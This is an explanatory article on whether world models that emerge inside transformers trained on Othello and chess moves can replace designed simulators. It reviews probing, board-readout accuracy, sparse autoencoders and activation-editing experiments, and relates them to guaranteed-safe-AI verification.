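# Can world models learned inside neural networks replace designed simulators?

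## What would a network's internal world model have to provide to replace a designed simulator?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a representation of an environment inside an AI system, such as the position on a game board, the layout of a room, or the condition of a patient. Engineers have long written such models by hand. A designed simulator is a separate component of an AI system whose states and rules people specified and can inspect. Researchers have also found world models that nobody wrote, usually called emergent world models, inside neural networks trained for another purpose, such as predicting the next word of a text or the next move of a game. If people could read and edit an emergent world model reliably enough, they might not need to build a simulator. It is easiest to see what this reliability involves in a small world with exact rules, such as the board game Othello,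 which much of the research uses.

### One move, and the program that computes it

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Letters A to H name the columns from left to right, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows from top to bottom. The game starts with four discs in the centre, white on D4 and E5 and black on D5 and E4. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs, along a row, column or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips the opposing discs in every such line. A player who cannot flip anything passes. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

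The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* works through an opening. Black moves first and may play C4, D3, E6 or F5. If Black plays C4, the white disc on D4 lies between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black. White may then play C3, C5 or E3. If White plays C3, the disc on D4 lies diagonally between white discs on C3 and E5, so it turns white again. The disc has changed colour twice, but the game record lists only the moves "C4, C3".

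A designed simulator keeps track of such changes. *Source code for othello*, a short Python file for university teaching, stores the state as a grid of 64 numbers and the player whose turn it is. One function finds the flips by walking from the proposed square across opposing discs in each of eight directions. It counts those discs as flips if the walk ends on a disc of the player's own colour. Other functions list the legal moves, carry out a move, and copy the game so that a program can try a move without changing the real board. Given the official starting position and Black's C4, such a program returns the new board and White's three legal replies. It can also return the result of a move that nobody has made. If White had chosen E3, for example, White would hold E3, E4 and E5, and Black would hold C4, D4 and D5. OpenSpiel's *Core API Reference*, the manual for a research library of games,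 describes standard calls that do the same kind of work, including one that applies an action with a legality check.

An overseer can check the program because the rule is written in one place and applies to every position. The flip function is about a dozen lines long, and anyone who knows Othello can compare it with the official rules. Automatic tests also help. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model write game simulators in Python from a description of the rules and some sample games. They turned every recorded transition into a test and sent the failures back to the language model until the code passed or the budget ran out.

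*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) concluded that perfect accuracy on transitions from random games does not show that a simulator is good enough to play with. The study used a rare rule, which a sample of random games can easily miss. If the simulator is written in code, an overseer who distrusts the sample can still read the rule.

### State and rules

The idea of a world model is older than AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and uses it to try out alternatives before acting. Craik's model both represents the current state of the world and predicts what could happen next, but later writers have often used the term for only one of these functions. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?*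 (Ding et al., 2024) sorts the literature into work on internal representation and work on future prediction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, makes the same distinction and adds that the two kinds of model fail differently, since a video generator can produce realistic futures while failing to track hidden facts that matter for control.

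In the weaker sense, then, a world model represents the present state of an environment. In the stronger sense it also contains the transition rule, which gives the next state from the present state and an action:

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

In Othello, $s_t$ is the 64 squares plus the player to move, $a_t$ is the move, and $T$ is the rule for flipping discs. If chance is involved, the rule gives a probability for each possible next state. A photograph of the board after C4 is a world model in the weaker sense, and the Python file is one in the stronger sense. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text world model in the stronger sense, as a model that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a description of the next state.

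A model can predict the next state without being readable. Many AI systems contain a learned world-model module, a separate network that engineers trained to predict what happens next without specifying its internal variables. An overseer knows where the module is and what it is for, but its rules are about as hard to see as those of any other network. For this reason, Li, Wang and colleagues distinguish systems in which a language model computes the transition to the next state itself from systems in which it writes code to compute it.

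### How a transformer works, and how researchers look inside

Most of the networks in this debate are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. To train one, engineers split sequences into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and single moves in a game network. The network receives the start of a sequence and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the training loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss depends only on this probability, not directly on any board or city the sequences describe.

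In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network of this kind, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are filled before play starts. The network began with random weights and received no information about the rules or the layout of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to D4.

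Inside a transformer, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in Othello-GPT). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, eight in this case. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so that in outline

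$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{(what layer } l+1 \text{ contributes)}.$$

This running total is called the residual stream. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare it to a computer memory with addresses that the parts of the network read from and write to. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into scores for the next token. If Othello-GPT keeps track of the board, the residual stream should contain traces of it.

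The simplest instrument for finding them is the linear probe, a classifier that reads a quantity from the activations by a weighted sum. For a single square of the board it has the form

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx),$$

where $x$ is the residual-stream vector after some layer and $W$ holds three sets of 512 weights, one each for "empty", "black" and "white". The three weighted sums $z_1, z_2, z_3$ become probabilities through the softmax function, $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Researchers leave the network as it is, train only $W$ on positions whose true boards they know, and then measure its accuracy on positions they held back. For Othello an ordinary program computes the true boards. The designed simulator thus supplies the answer key, and in a domain that has no simulator, researchers must get their labels from somewhere else.

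A probe can also succeed on information that the network never uses. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. From philosophical theories of representation, they draw three conditions for representing a feature: the activations must carry information about it, they must influence behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and the network must be capable of getting the feature wrong. Standard probing tests only the first condition.

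To learn whether the information matters, researchers intervene by changing the activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activations until their probe decoded a board that differed on one square. They then let the computation continue and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

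### A definition for the weaker sense

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turned these practices into a definition. They start from a world $W$, here the game on the table, and an observation function $\alpha$ that produces the network's input, here the list of moves. They cut the network in two. The earlier part, $f_1$, turns the input into activations $Z$, and the later part, $f_2$, turns the activations into an output. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are two simple functions, $\varphi$ from the world to $M$ and $g$ from the activations to $M$, that agree:

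$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w))).$$

For Othello, $M$ is the 64 squares, $\varphi$ amounts to looking at the board, and $g$ can be a linear probe. The functions have to be simple because a complex enough $g$ could work out the board from the moves, and its success would then reveal little about the network. The definition concerns what is inside the network, not how well it performs. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see no use in saying it has a model of the game.

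Further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no comparably simple function extracts it straight from the input. In Othello, for example, the move list directly shows whether a square is occupied, but the colour of its disc depends on all the flips since the disc was placed. Judging a probe therefore requires knowing the score that simple features of the input already allow (the floor) and the gap between that score and the best possible one (the headroom). A world model is "emergent" if no comparably simple function extracts it from the output either. A representation of sentiment inside a network whose task is to report sentiment would not qualify, because the output already gives the sentiment.

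The model is "causal" if its state predicts some aspect of the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg take their example from a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment, and the network wrote negative text when the experimenters fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The model is "causally complete" if it determines the output entirely, which Li and colleagues think is unlikely for something like ChatGPT. It is "local" if it works only in some situations, and they speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

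The definition is deliberately easy to satisfy. Its equations need to hold only approximately, so a network that mixes a world model with unrelated rules of thumb can qualify. It also covers only states and leaves the effects of actions to future work. A network could therefore satisfy it even if an overseer had no way to use the network to compute the board after C3 from the board after C4.

### What a safety guarantee needs from a world model

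Some safety proposals need that step. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its environment. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability of failure.

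Othello offers a small example of how a specification, a world model and a verifier work together. A disc in a corner can't be flipped, so a cautious designer might write a specification that forbids any move that lets the opponent take a corner on the next turn. The world model is a simulator that returns the board after each candidate move, along with the opponent's legal replies. The verifier checks whether any of those replies takes a corner. It needs the simulator because the same move can be dangerous only on some boards, as with a move to G7, next to the corner H8.

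Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model answer queries about what would happen as a result of a given output, in enough detail to express the specification. It should cover every future effect relevant to safety and represent its own uncertainty. They also calculate how model errors weaken the safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a policy that is provably safe according to the model is safe in reality over $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Over the 60 moves of a full Othello game, this lower bound is about 55% with an error rate of 1% per move and more than 99% with a rate of 0.01%.

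The guarantee holds only relative to the model, so even a correct proof offers no protection if the model is wrong. This is why they want a model that people can interpret. Their scale for world models starts at Level 0, where assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's construction. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, and Level 2 uses machine-learned causal models that people can test against human-made ones. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited the model. At Level 4, it is formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 uses no model and instead requires the specification to hold in every possible world. A newly trained language model belongs at Level 0, however much it has learned about the world, because nobody has yet extracted that knowledge and checked it.

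A readable network would remove the need to build a second model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that hand-made models of the world economy or of human users may never be accurate enough. A network trained on enormous amounts of data may already represent the relevant facts. They also consider extracting an interpretable policy from a network and proving things about it directly. They suggest this may be harder, since the rules of chess are simpler than any policy that plays chess well, but they regard the choice between the two approaches as an empirical question for each domain.

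### Five tests

A correct Othello program that a player consults before every move has the following five properties. An emergent world model would need all five to replace the program.

1. Readout: people can decode the state from the activations. After Black's C4, a probe should report a black disc on D4, although the move list never mentions D4.
2. Rules: people can decode the transition rule as well. Researchers should be able to find what links White's C3 to the flip on D4, in a form that also predicts the flips of moves nobody has tried.
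3. Coverage: the decoded state and rule are right in every state the agent may meet. A method that works in ordinary midgame positions should also work after a forced pass, or on a lopsided board that no strong player would allow.
4. Editing: changes to the decoded state have the right effects. If a researcher rewrites D4 from black to white after Black's C4, White's legal replies should change from C3, C5 and E3 to B4, C5, D6, E3 and F4.
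5. Use: the network's behaviour depends on what people decoded. A prediction of C3 for White should depend on the black disc at D4, and not merely on how often C3 follows C4 in the training games.

The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg directly addresses readout, and its causal condition is relevant to editing and use. It sets aside the transition rule, and it allows a local world model, which would not meet the coverage requirement. The guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want depend on both the transition rule and coverage, because a verifier has to check untried moves on boards that nobody has seen yet.

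## Can the board be read from a network trained only on game moves?

Readout, the first of the five tests, measures whether people can decode the state of the board from a network's activations. In both Othello and chess, a linear probe on the right layer identifies what is on a single square more than 99% of the time. Researchers reached this result after first training probes on the wrong labels. The figure needs to be corrected before anyone compares it with a simulator's, because a predictor can get much of the score without working out any disc flips in Othello, and a usable board needs all 64 squares to be right at once.

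### Chess prompts and Othello probes

In the first experiment, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer transformer from random weights on up to 200,000 chess games. Their paper, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, writes each move as a starting square and a destination, so "f1b5" moves whatever stands on f1 to b5. This notation lets researchers test the network without a probe, by giving it only the starting square of the next move. If the network has kept track of a bishop on f1, it should follow "f1" with a square that the bishop can reach. Across 1,000 test positions, it predicted a legal destination 97.7% of the time when given the square of the piece that moved next in the game, and 91.9% of the time when given the square of another movable piece.

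To test directly whether the network tracked where pieces were, the researchers inserted the letter of the moving piece into some of the training moves. They could then end a prompt with "N", for knight, and see which square the network predicted. In at least 99.6% of positions, it predicted the square of a piece of the requested type that could legally move. After training on only 15,000 games, the figure was about 90%.

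These tests show that information about the pieces is somewhere in the network. But each prompt concerns one piece, the test set left out pawns, and the answers partly reflect which moves good players prefer. Reading a whole board requires examining the network's activations.

In 2022, Li and colleagues trained one copy of their network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The first copy's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions and the second copy's in 5.17%. Memorised games could not explain the first result. When the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

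They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly. Even at the best layer they got 20.4% of squares wrong, compared with about 27% for probes on a network with random weights. So Li and colleagues gave the probe a hidden layer:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The error fell to 1.7% on the network that had learned from random games and to 9.4% on the one that had learned from championship games. With random weights it stayed near 26%. They concluded that Othello-GPT does represent the board, but not in a simple linear form.

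This would have been awkward for an overseer, because a probe with a hidden layer may have done part of the work itself.

### Why "black" fails and "mine" works

Linear probes had done poorly because of how the squares were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) re-examined the same network and labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player to move. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at its best layer. With black and white labels, the linear probe never got above 75%, while the nonlinear probe reached 98.7%.

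The opening moves C4 and C3 show how differently the two sets of labels behave.

| Position | To move | D4 | D4, relative | E4 | E4, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | white | yours | black | mine |
| After Black's C4 | White | black | yours | black | yours |
| After White's C3 | Black | white | yours | black | mine |

The disc on D4 changes colour twice but keeps the same relative label. The relative label of the disc on E4 changes with every move, although the disc itself never changes colour.

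Suppose the network stores the ownership of a disc as a number $o$, which is $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". Let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc is black exactly when $o$ and $t$ have the same sign, so its colour is the product $o \times t$. A linear probe can't multiply the two numbers. It can only compute a score of the form $ao + bt + c$ and answer "black" when the score is positive. To be right in all four cases it would need

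$$
\begin{aligned}
a + b + c &> 0 && \text{(mine, Black to move: black)}\\
-a - b + c &> 0 && \text{(yours, White to move: black)}\\
a - b + c &< 0 && \text{(mine, White to move: white)}\\
-a + b + c &< 0 && \text{(yours, Black to move: white)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the first two lines gives $c > 0$, and adding the last two gives $c < 0$, so no choice of weights satisfies both. A probe for "mine" avoids this problem because $o$ alone gives the answer. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is probably how the nonlinear probe succeeded.

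The linear probe for black and white probably got most of its 75% accuracy from telling empty squares from occupied ones, which takes no knowledge of flips. In Li and colleagues' data, a probe that always predicts "empty" is right about 47% of the time. A probe that identified every empty square correctly but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about $47 + 53/2 = 73.5\%$ of the time. The linear probe and the probe on random weights both did little better than that.

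Relative labels also suit the task because the rule for legal moves depends only on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's. A network that stores ownership can apply one rule on every turn, whereas a network that stores colours needs two versions of the rule or an extra step. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, give this reason for choosing the same labels. Both teams also found units of the attention mechanism that draw only on the current player's moves or only on the opponent's, which in a game without passes means every second move in the list.

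### Smaller networks, chess and language models

Hazineh and colleagues also tested how small a network can be and still represent the board. They trained versions of Othello-GPT with one to eight layers on about 20 million games. In the eight-layer version, the linear probe for relative labels was right on 90.8% of squares after the first layer and 99.5% after the sixth. First-layer accuracy was similar in networks with one, four and eight layers. The smallest network, with one layer and a single attention unit, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. So even one layer yields a rough board, but when Hazineh and colleagues edited the activations of one-layer networks, they found no sign that the networks used that board.

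These Othello results came from random games, which cover the possible positions far more evenly than human play does. The network trained on championship games had given worse readings, and it was unclear whether this was because the games were human or because there were too few of them. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected there were too few, and turned to chess because it has plenty of data. Karvonen trained two networks, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks read the games one character at a time in ordinary notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicted the next character. Their moves were legal 99.6% and 99.8% of the time.

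A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possibilities. Karvonen trained one set of linear probes for White's turns and another for Black's. Within each set the player to move is always the same, so a piece's colour determines whether it belongs to that player, and the probes don't have to compute colour as the product of ownership and turn. On 10,000 games that neither the networks nor the probes had trained on, the best probes correctly classified 99.1% of squares for the smaller network and 99.6% for the larger one, compared with about 75% for networks with random weights.

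At least half of a chessboard's squares are empty, so overall accuracy could hide poor results on the pieces. Karvonen therefore also reported an F1 score for each kind of piece. This score combines precision (the share of reported pieces that are really there) with recall (the share of pieces on the board that the probe reports), and a perfect score is 1. The lowest was 0.973, for the opponent's rooks in the smaller network. With random weights, the scores for pieces ranged from about 0.47 to 0.68. A probe can evidently read the board from a network trained on human games, given enough of them.

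In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with and without its earlier training on text. Every model reached an error rate below 0.1% on the full set of random games. Earlier training on text often made the models slower to learn.

Yuan and Søgaard compared models in pairs rather than decoding the board square by square. They learned a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, then measured how similar the vectors were. The similarity ranged from 69% to 97%, which they consider stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. That seems too generous, because two networks can have similar activations if both record which squares are occupied, without either computing which discs flip. The models were also trained on only 20,000 games each.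 After that many random games, between 24% and 38% of their predicted moves were still illegal. The study shows that many kinds of transformer can learn Othello, but it adds little to what is known about reading the board.

### How much of the score needs any flips?

Anyone can fill in a good part of an Othello board from the move list without tracking captures, because many discs still have their original colour. These squares count towards a probe's accuracy even if the network has computed nothing about captures. The usual control is to probe a network with random weights, but this is a weak test because such a network may scramble information that is plain in the input.

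Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a stricter comparison. The researcher first chooses a set of simple facts about the input and trains ordinary predictors on them, without using the network at all. Their best accuracy is the floor, and the best accuracy that the complete input allows is the ceiling. The share of the headroom between them that a probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

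In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The floor depends on which facts count as simple, so Garg tried three sets, each including the one before. Predictors given only the square and the move number reached 0.62. Adding how far the square was from the latest move, and whether it was among the last four moves, raised this to 0.66. The third set added whether anyone had played on the square, which player, and how long ago. These facts describe the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, and they raised the floor to about 0.80. Much of that score comes from empty squares, and on occupied squares alone these predictors were right only about 64% of the time.

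Garg then trained new probes on the original Othello-GPT, using 1,000 random games, and compared them with the third floor.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty | linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −30% |
| Black/white/empty | nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 45% |
| Mine/yours/empty | linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white scores below the floor, which is set by predictors with no access to the network. The comparison is slightly unfair because those predictors could be nonlinear, but when Garg allowed only linear ones, the floor was 0.76, still a little above the probe. The low score is not evidence for or against the network having the information. On the same network, the relative probe recovers nearly everything that flips add to the board.

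The nonlinear probe's 45% probably reflects the amount of probe training rather than a weakness in the original result. Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and treats their scores as lower bounds. Measured from the same floor, the 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported covers roughly 90% of the headroom. The share is lower for shallow networks, with the 90.8% that Hazineh and colleagues measured after one layer covering only about half. Both shares are rough because they combine different sets of games.

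Predictors that guessed at likely flips would raise Garg's floor and leave less room for a probe to beat it. The case of chess is less clear, because Garg's reanalysis did not include Karvonen's probes. Chess notation often records which piece has landed on which square, so a floor that uses the move list could be well above the 75% that Karvonen found with random weights. The same concern applies to language models, because the spelling of a place name can hint at its location.

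### From single squares to whole boards

A simulator returns a complete board, and one wrong disc can change which moves are legal. If a probe is right on each square with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, all 64 squares are right with probability $p^{64}$:

$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53, \qquad 0.996^{64} \approx 0.77, \qquad 0.999^{64} \approx 0.94.$$

At 99% accuracy per square, nearly half of all boards contain a mistake. At 99.6%, the best figure for both Othello and chess, almost a quarter do.

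Real errors need not be independent, so the average accuracy alone doesn't determine how many boards contain an error. At 99% accuracy per square, a board has 0.64 wrong squares on average. The share of faulty boards could then be anywhere from 1%, if every square on those boards were wrong, to 64%, if each had exactly one wrong square. At 99.6%, the range is about 0.4% to 26%. Some clustering of errors is likely in Othello, because one move can flip several discs, and a network that misses the capture may get all of them wrong.

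Nanda and colleagues come closest to measuring how often the whole board can be read correctly. For each point in the game, they looked for the earliest layer at which their linear probes had all 64 squares right, and they charted how often no layer did. They give no overall percentage, but the chart shows these failures becoming more common as the game goes on. Accuracy on single squares also drops near the end. Errors are therefore concentrated late in the game, and an average over the whole game overstates how reliably late boards can be read.

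It isn't clear why the late boards are worse. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network's predictions of the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than its board. This held even when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make each legal move possible. They suggest that the network may have a shortcut for the endgame, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. It might then have little need for an exact board. Or it might learn a shortcut because it cannot compute late boards well.

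Forced passes are another weak spot. The move list does not mark them, so after a pass the network has to infer that the same player moves again. If it gets this wrong, it swaps every "mine" and "yours". Garg found that Othello-GPT's predicted move was legal in 99.94% of positions overall but in only 98.67% of those just after a pass, an error rate more than 20 times as high. These results are for moves, not decoded boards, but they suggest that an overseer should check board readings after a pass separately.

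The remaining errors are a practical problem because an overseer cannot tell from a decoded board alone whether it is wrong. In Othello, the overseer could check the board against a simulator, but the network was supposed to replace that simulator.

### What a probe can miss

All these probes needed labels, and the first set nearly kept researchers from finding that the network represents the board linearly. Li and colleagues tested for black and white because those are the natural categories for a person looking at the board. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger of such choices as "projecting our preconceptions". A probe measures how well the activations predict the property it was given, which doesn't show whether a different property would have fitted better.

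Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find a network's variables without deciding on them first. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input. Here the input is a residual-stream vector $x$, which the autoencoder rebuilds as

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b.$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is present. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, so only a few are active for any input. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for something a person can recognise.

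In board games, what can be read from a network can be checked against the true board. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on each of two networks, Othello-GPT and a chess network by Karvonen. They first used 1,000 games to find features that reliably indicated a particular piece on a particular square, meaning that the piece was there at least 95% of the time when the feature was active. On 1,000 new games, they then rebuilt the board by placing a piece wherever one of its reliable features was active, and compared the result with the true board.

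The best autoencoders scored an F1 of 0.85 in chess and 0.95 in Othello, while linear probes scored 0.98 and 0.99. The autoencoders scored below 0.1 on networks with random weights, so their success depends on what the networks had learned. However, they missed some information that the probes recovered. The gap was much larger when Karvonen and colleagues used only the single feature that best matched each combination of piece and square. The average F1 was then 0.48 in chess and 0.52 in Othello. Many features seem to respond to a common arrangement of several pieces. When such a feature is active, it may be a good sign that a knight is on f3, for example, but it is inactive in most other positions with a knight there.

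The autoencoders found features that go beyond the position of single pieces. One was active when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board. But people still had to work out what each feature meant, and for the scores they compared features with a list of board properties they had drawn up themselves. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such a list can leave out things that matter. An autoencoder can find a variable that nobody had thought of, but people still have to identify it, and they can't tell from the autoencoder whether the set of variables is complete.

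Labels for the piece on each square can leave out information about a chess game. Karvonen found that the chess networks also carry information about player strength: a linear probe could tell weak players from strong ones about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% on random weights. Karvonen could find this because the Lichess data included the players' ratings and he chose to use them. The 13 labels per square also do not cover the whole state of the game. Whether a player may still castle depends on whether the king and rook have moved before, and a pawn can be captured *en passant* only on the move right after its two-square advance. Two positions can therefore have the same piece on every square but different legal moves. A chess program has to store these facts explicitly, and a probe for the 64 squares would miss them even if it read every square correctly.

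## Does editing the decoded board change the moves as it should?

A probe can read a board that the network never uses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give a simple hypothetical example in which the activations have two parts, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. The board is in $Z_1$, but the later layers compute the next move from $Z_2$ alone. A probe with access to both parts could read every square, but changing $Z_1$ would not affect the moves. The one-layer Othello networks that Hazineh and colleagues trained may be a real case.

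Researchers can test whether the model uses the decoded board by editing it and leaving the list of moves alone. If the predictions then fit the edited board, the later layers must be using the changed information.

### One edit and its score

After Black opens with C4, Black has discs on C4, D4, E4 and D5, and White has one on E5. It is White's turn, so the correct label for D4 is "yours". Suppose a researcher changes that label to "mine".

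| White's move | Real board | Edited board | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | legal | illegal | D4 is no longer a black disc to flip |
| B4 | illegal | legal | C4 now lies between B4 and a white disc on D4 |
| D6 | illegal | legal | D5 now lies between D6 and D4 |
| F4 | illegal | legal | E4 now lies between F4 and D4 |
| C5, E3 | legal | legal | both depend on the white disc on E5 |

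Li and colleagues introduced the score used in the early Othello experiments. They count the legal moves on the edited board and take that many of the network's top predictions. The score is the number of illegal moves among those predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. In this example, the edited board has five legal moves, so they take the top five predictions. A perfect edit scores 0. If C3 stays in the top five and pushes out F4, the score is 2. Without an edit, the top five would be C3, C5, E3 and two moves with almost no probability. If those two are also illegal on the edited board, the score is 6.

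This score is lenient because it doesn't measure how much probability each move gets. Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* reports that in Nanda's first experiments with linear edits, the newly legal moves received much less probability than the moves that had been legal before.

### Editing by gradient descent

For their edits, Li and colleagues reversed the procedure for training a probe. They froze their nonlinear probe and adjusted the activations until it reported the edited board $B'$:

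$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector and $p(x)$ is the probe's reading of it. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the probe assigns low probability to the edited board $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The derivative points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so subtracting it repeatedly moves the reading towards $B'$. Li and colleagues edited only the vector of the latest move, starting after the fourth layer and repeating the edit after every later layer.

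The experiment covered 1,000 edits that led to boards a legal game can reach and 1,000 that led to boards no game can reach. The baseline was the unedited predictions, scored against the edited boards. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable ones. Under this scoring rule, every illegal move predicted displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94% of the edits leading to reachable boards produced no errors.

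To find which squares a prediction depends on, Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. When a move flipped two discs in a row, only the one next to the new disc had an effect. This is correct, because if the farther disc changes owner, the move still flips the nearer one, so it is still legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares had an effect too, as one would expect if its predictions depend on strategy as well as legality.

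### Adding a direction

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient procedure with a single addition at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,p_d.$$

The vector $p_d$ holds the linear probe's weights for one label on one square, such as "mine" on D4, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The probe's score for that label is $p_d \cdot x$, so adding $\alpha p_d$ to $x$ raises the score by $\alpha\lVert p_d\rVert^2$. Adding the "empty" direction erases a disc.

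| Edit | Experiment | Errors without edit | Errors with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable board | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable board | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit the board after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Remove the mark "just flipped" | Nanda and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.49 |

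The simple addition worked about as well as the gradient procedure. The result for late positions shows that the network's moves there still depend on the board, even if the network also has the endgame shortcut that Nanda and colleagues suspected.

The last row is for a separate variable. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also marks which discs the latest move flipped, and they subtracted this mark from one disc at a time. Errors fell, so the mark affects the predicted moves, but about five times as many remained as after an ordinary flip.

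### Removing a chess piece

Karvonen made the same kind of edit to two chess networks. For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. The game record still included the piece. Karvonen then drew five moves from the network's predictions and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece.

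Without the edit, the networks produced legal moves for the altered board only about 41% of the time, mostly because they kept moving the missing piece. The edit raised that rate to 92.0% for the larger network and 90.4% for the smaller one.

A network could do well on this measure by never moving the deleted piece, even if it didn't treat the square as empty. The results on the real board help to rule this out. After the edit, 14.6% of the larger network's moves were illegal on the real board and 8.0% were illegal on the altered board, so at least 6.6% were legal only because the piece was gone. For example, a queen might move to a square that a pawn really occupies.

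The edits had side effects, however. After Karvonen deleted a pawn on c2, the probe read the other pawns less clearly. The result may not hold for every chess network, since *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found only a weak causal link between the decoded board and the predicted moves.

### Editing the players' skill

Karvonen's networks also contain an estimate of how strong the players are. To edit it, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding the resulting vector should make the network predict the moves of stronger players, and subtracting it should do the opposite. To test this, Karvonen had the networks play 5,000 games in each condition against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, counting a draw as half a win.

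| Network and starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

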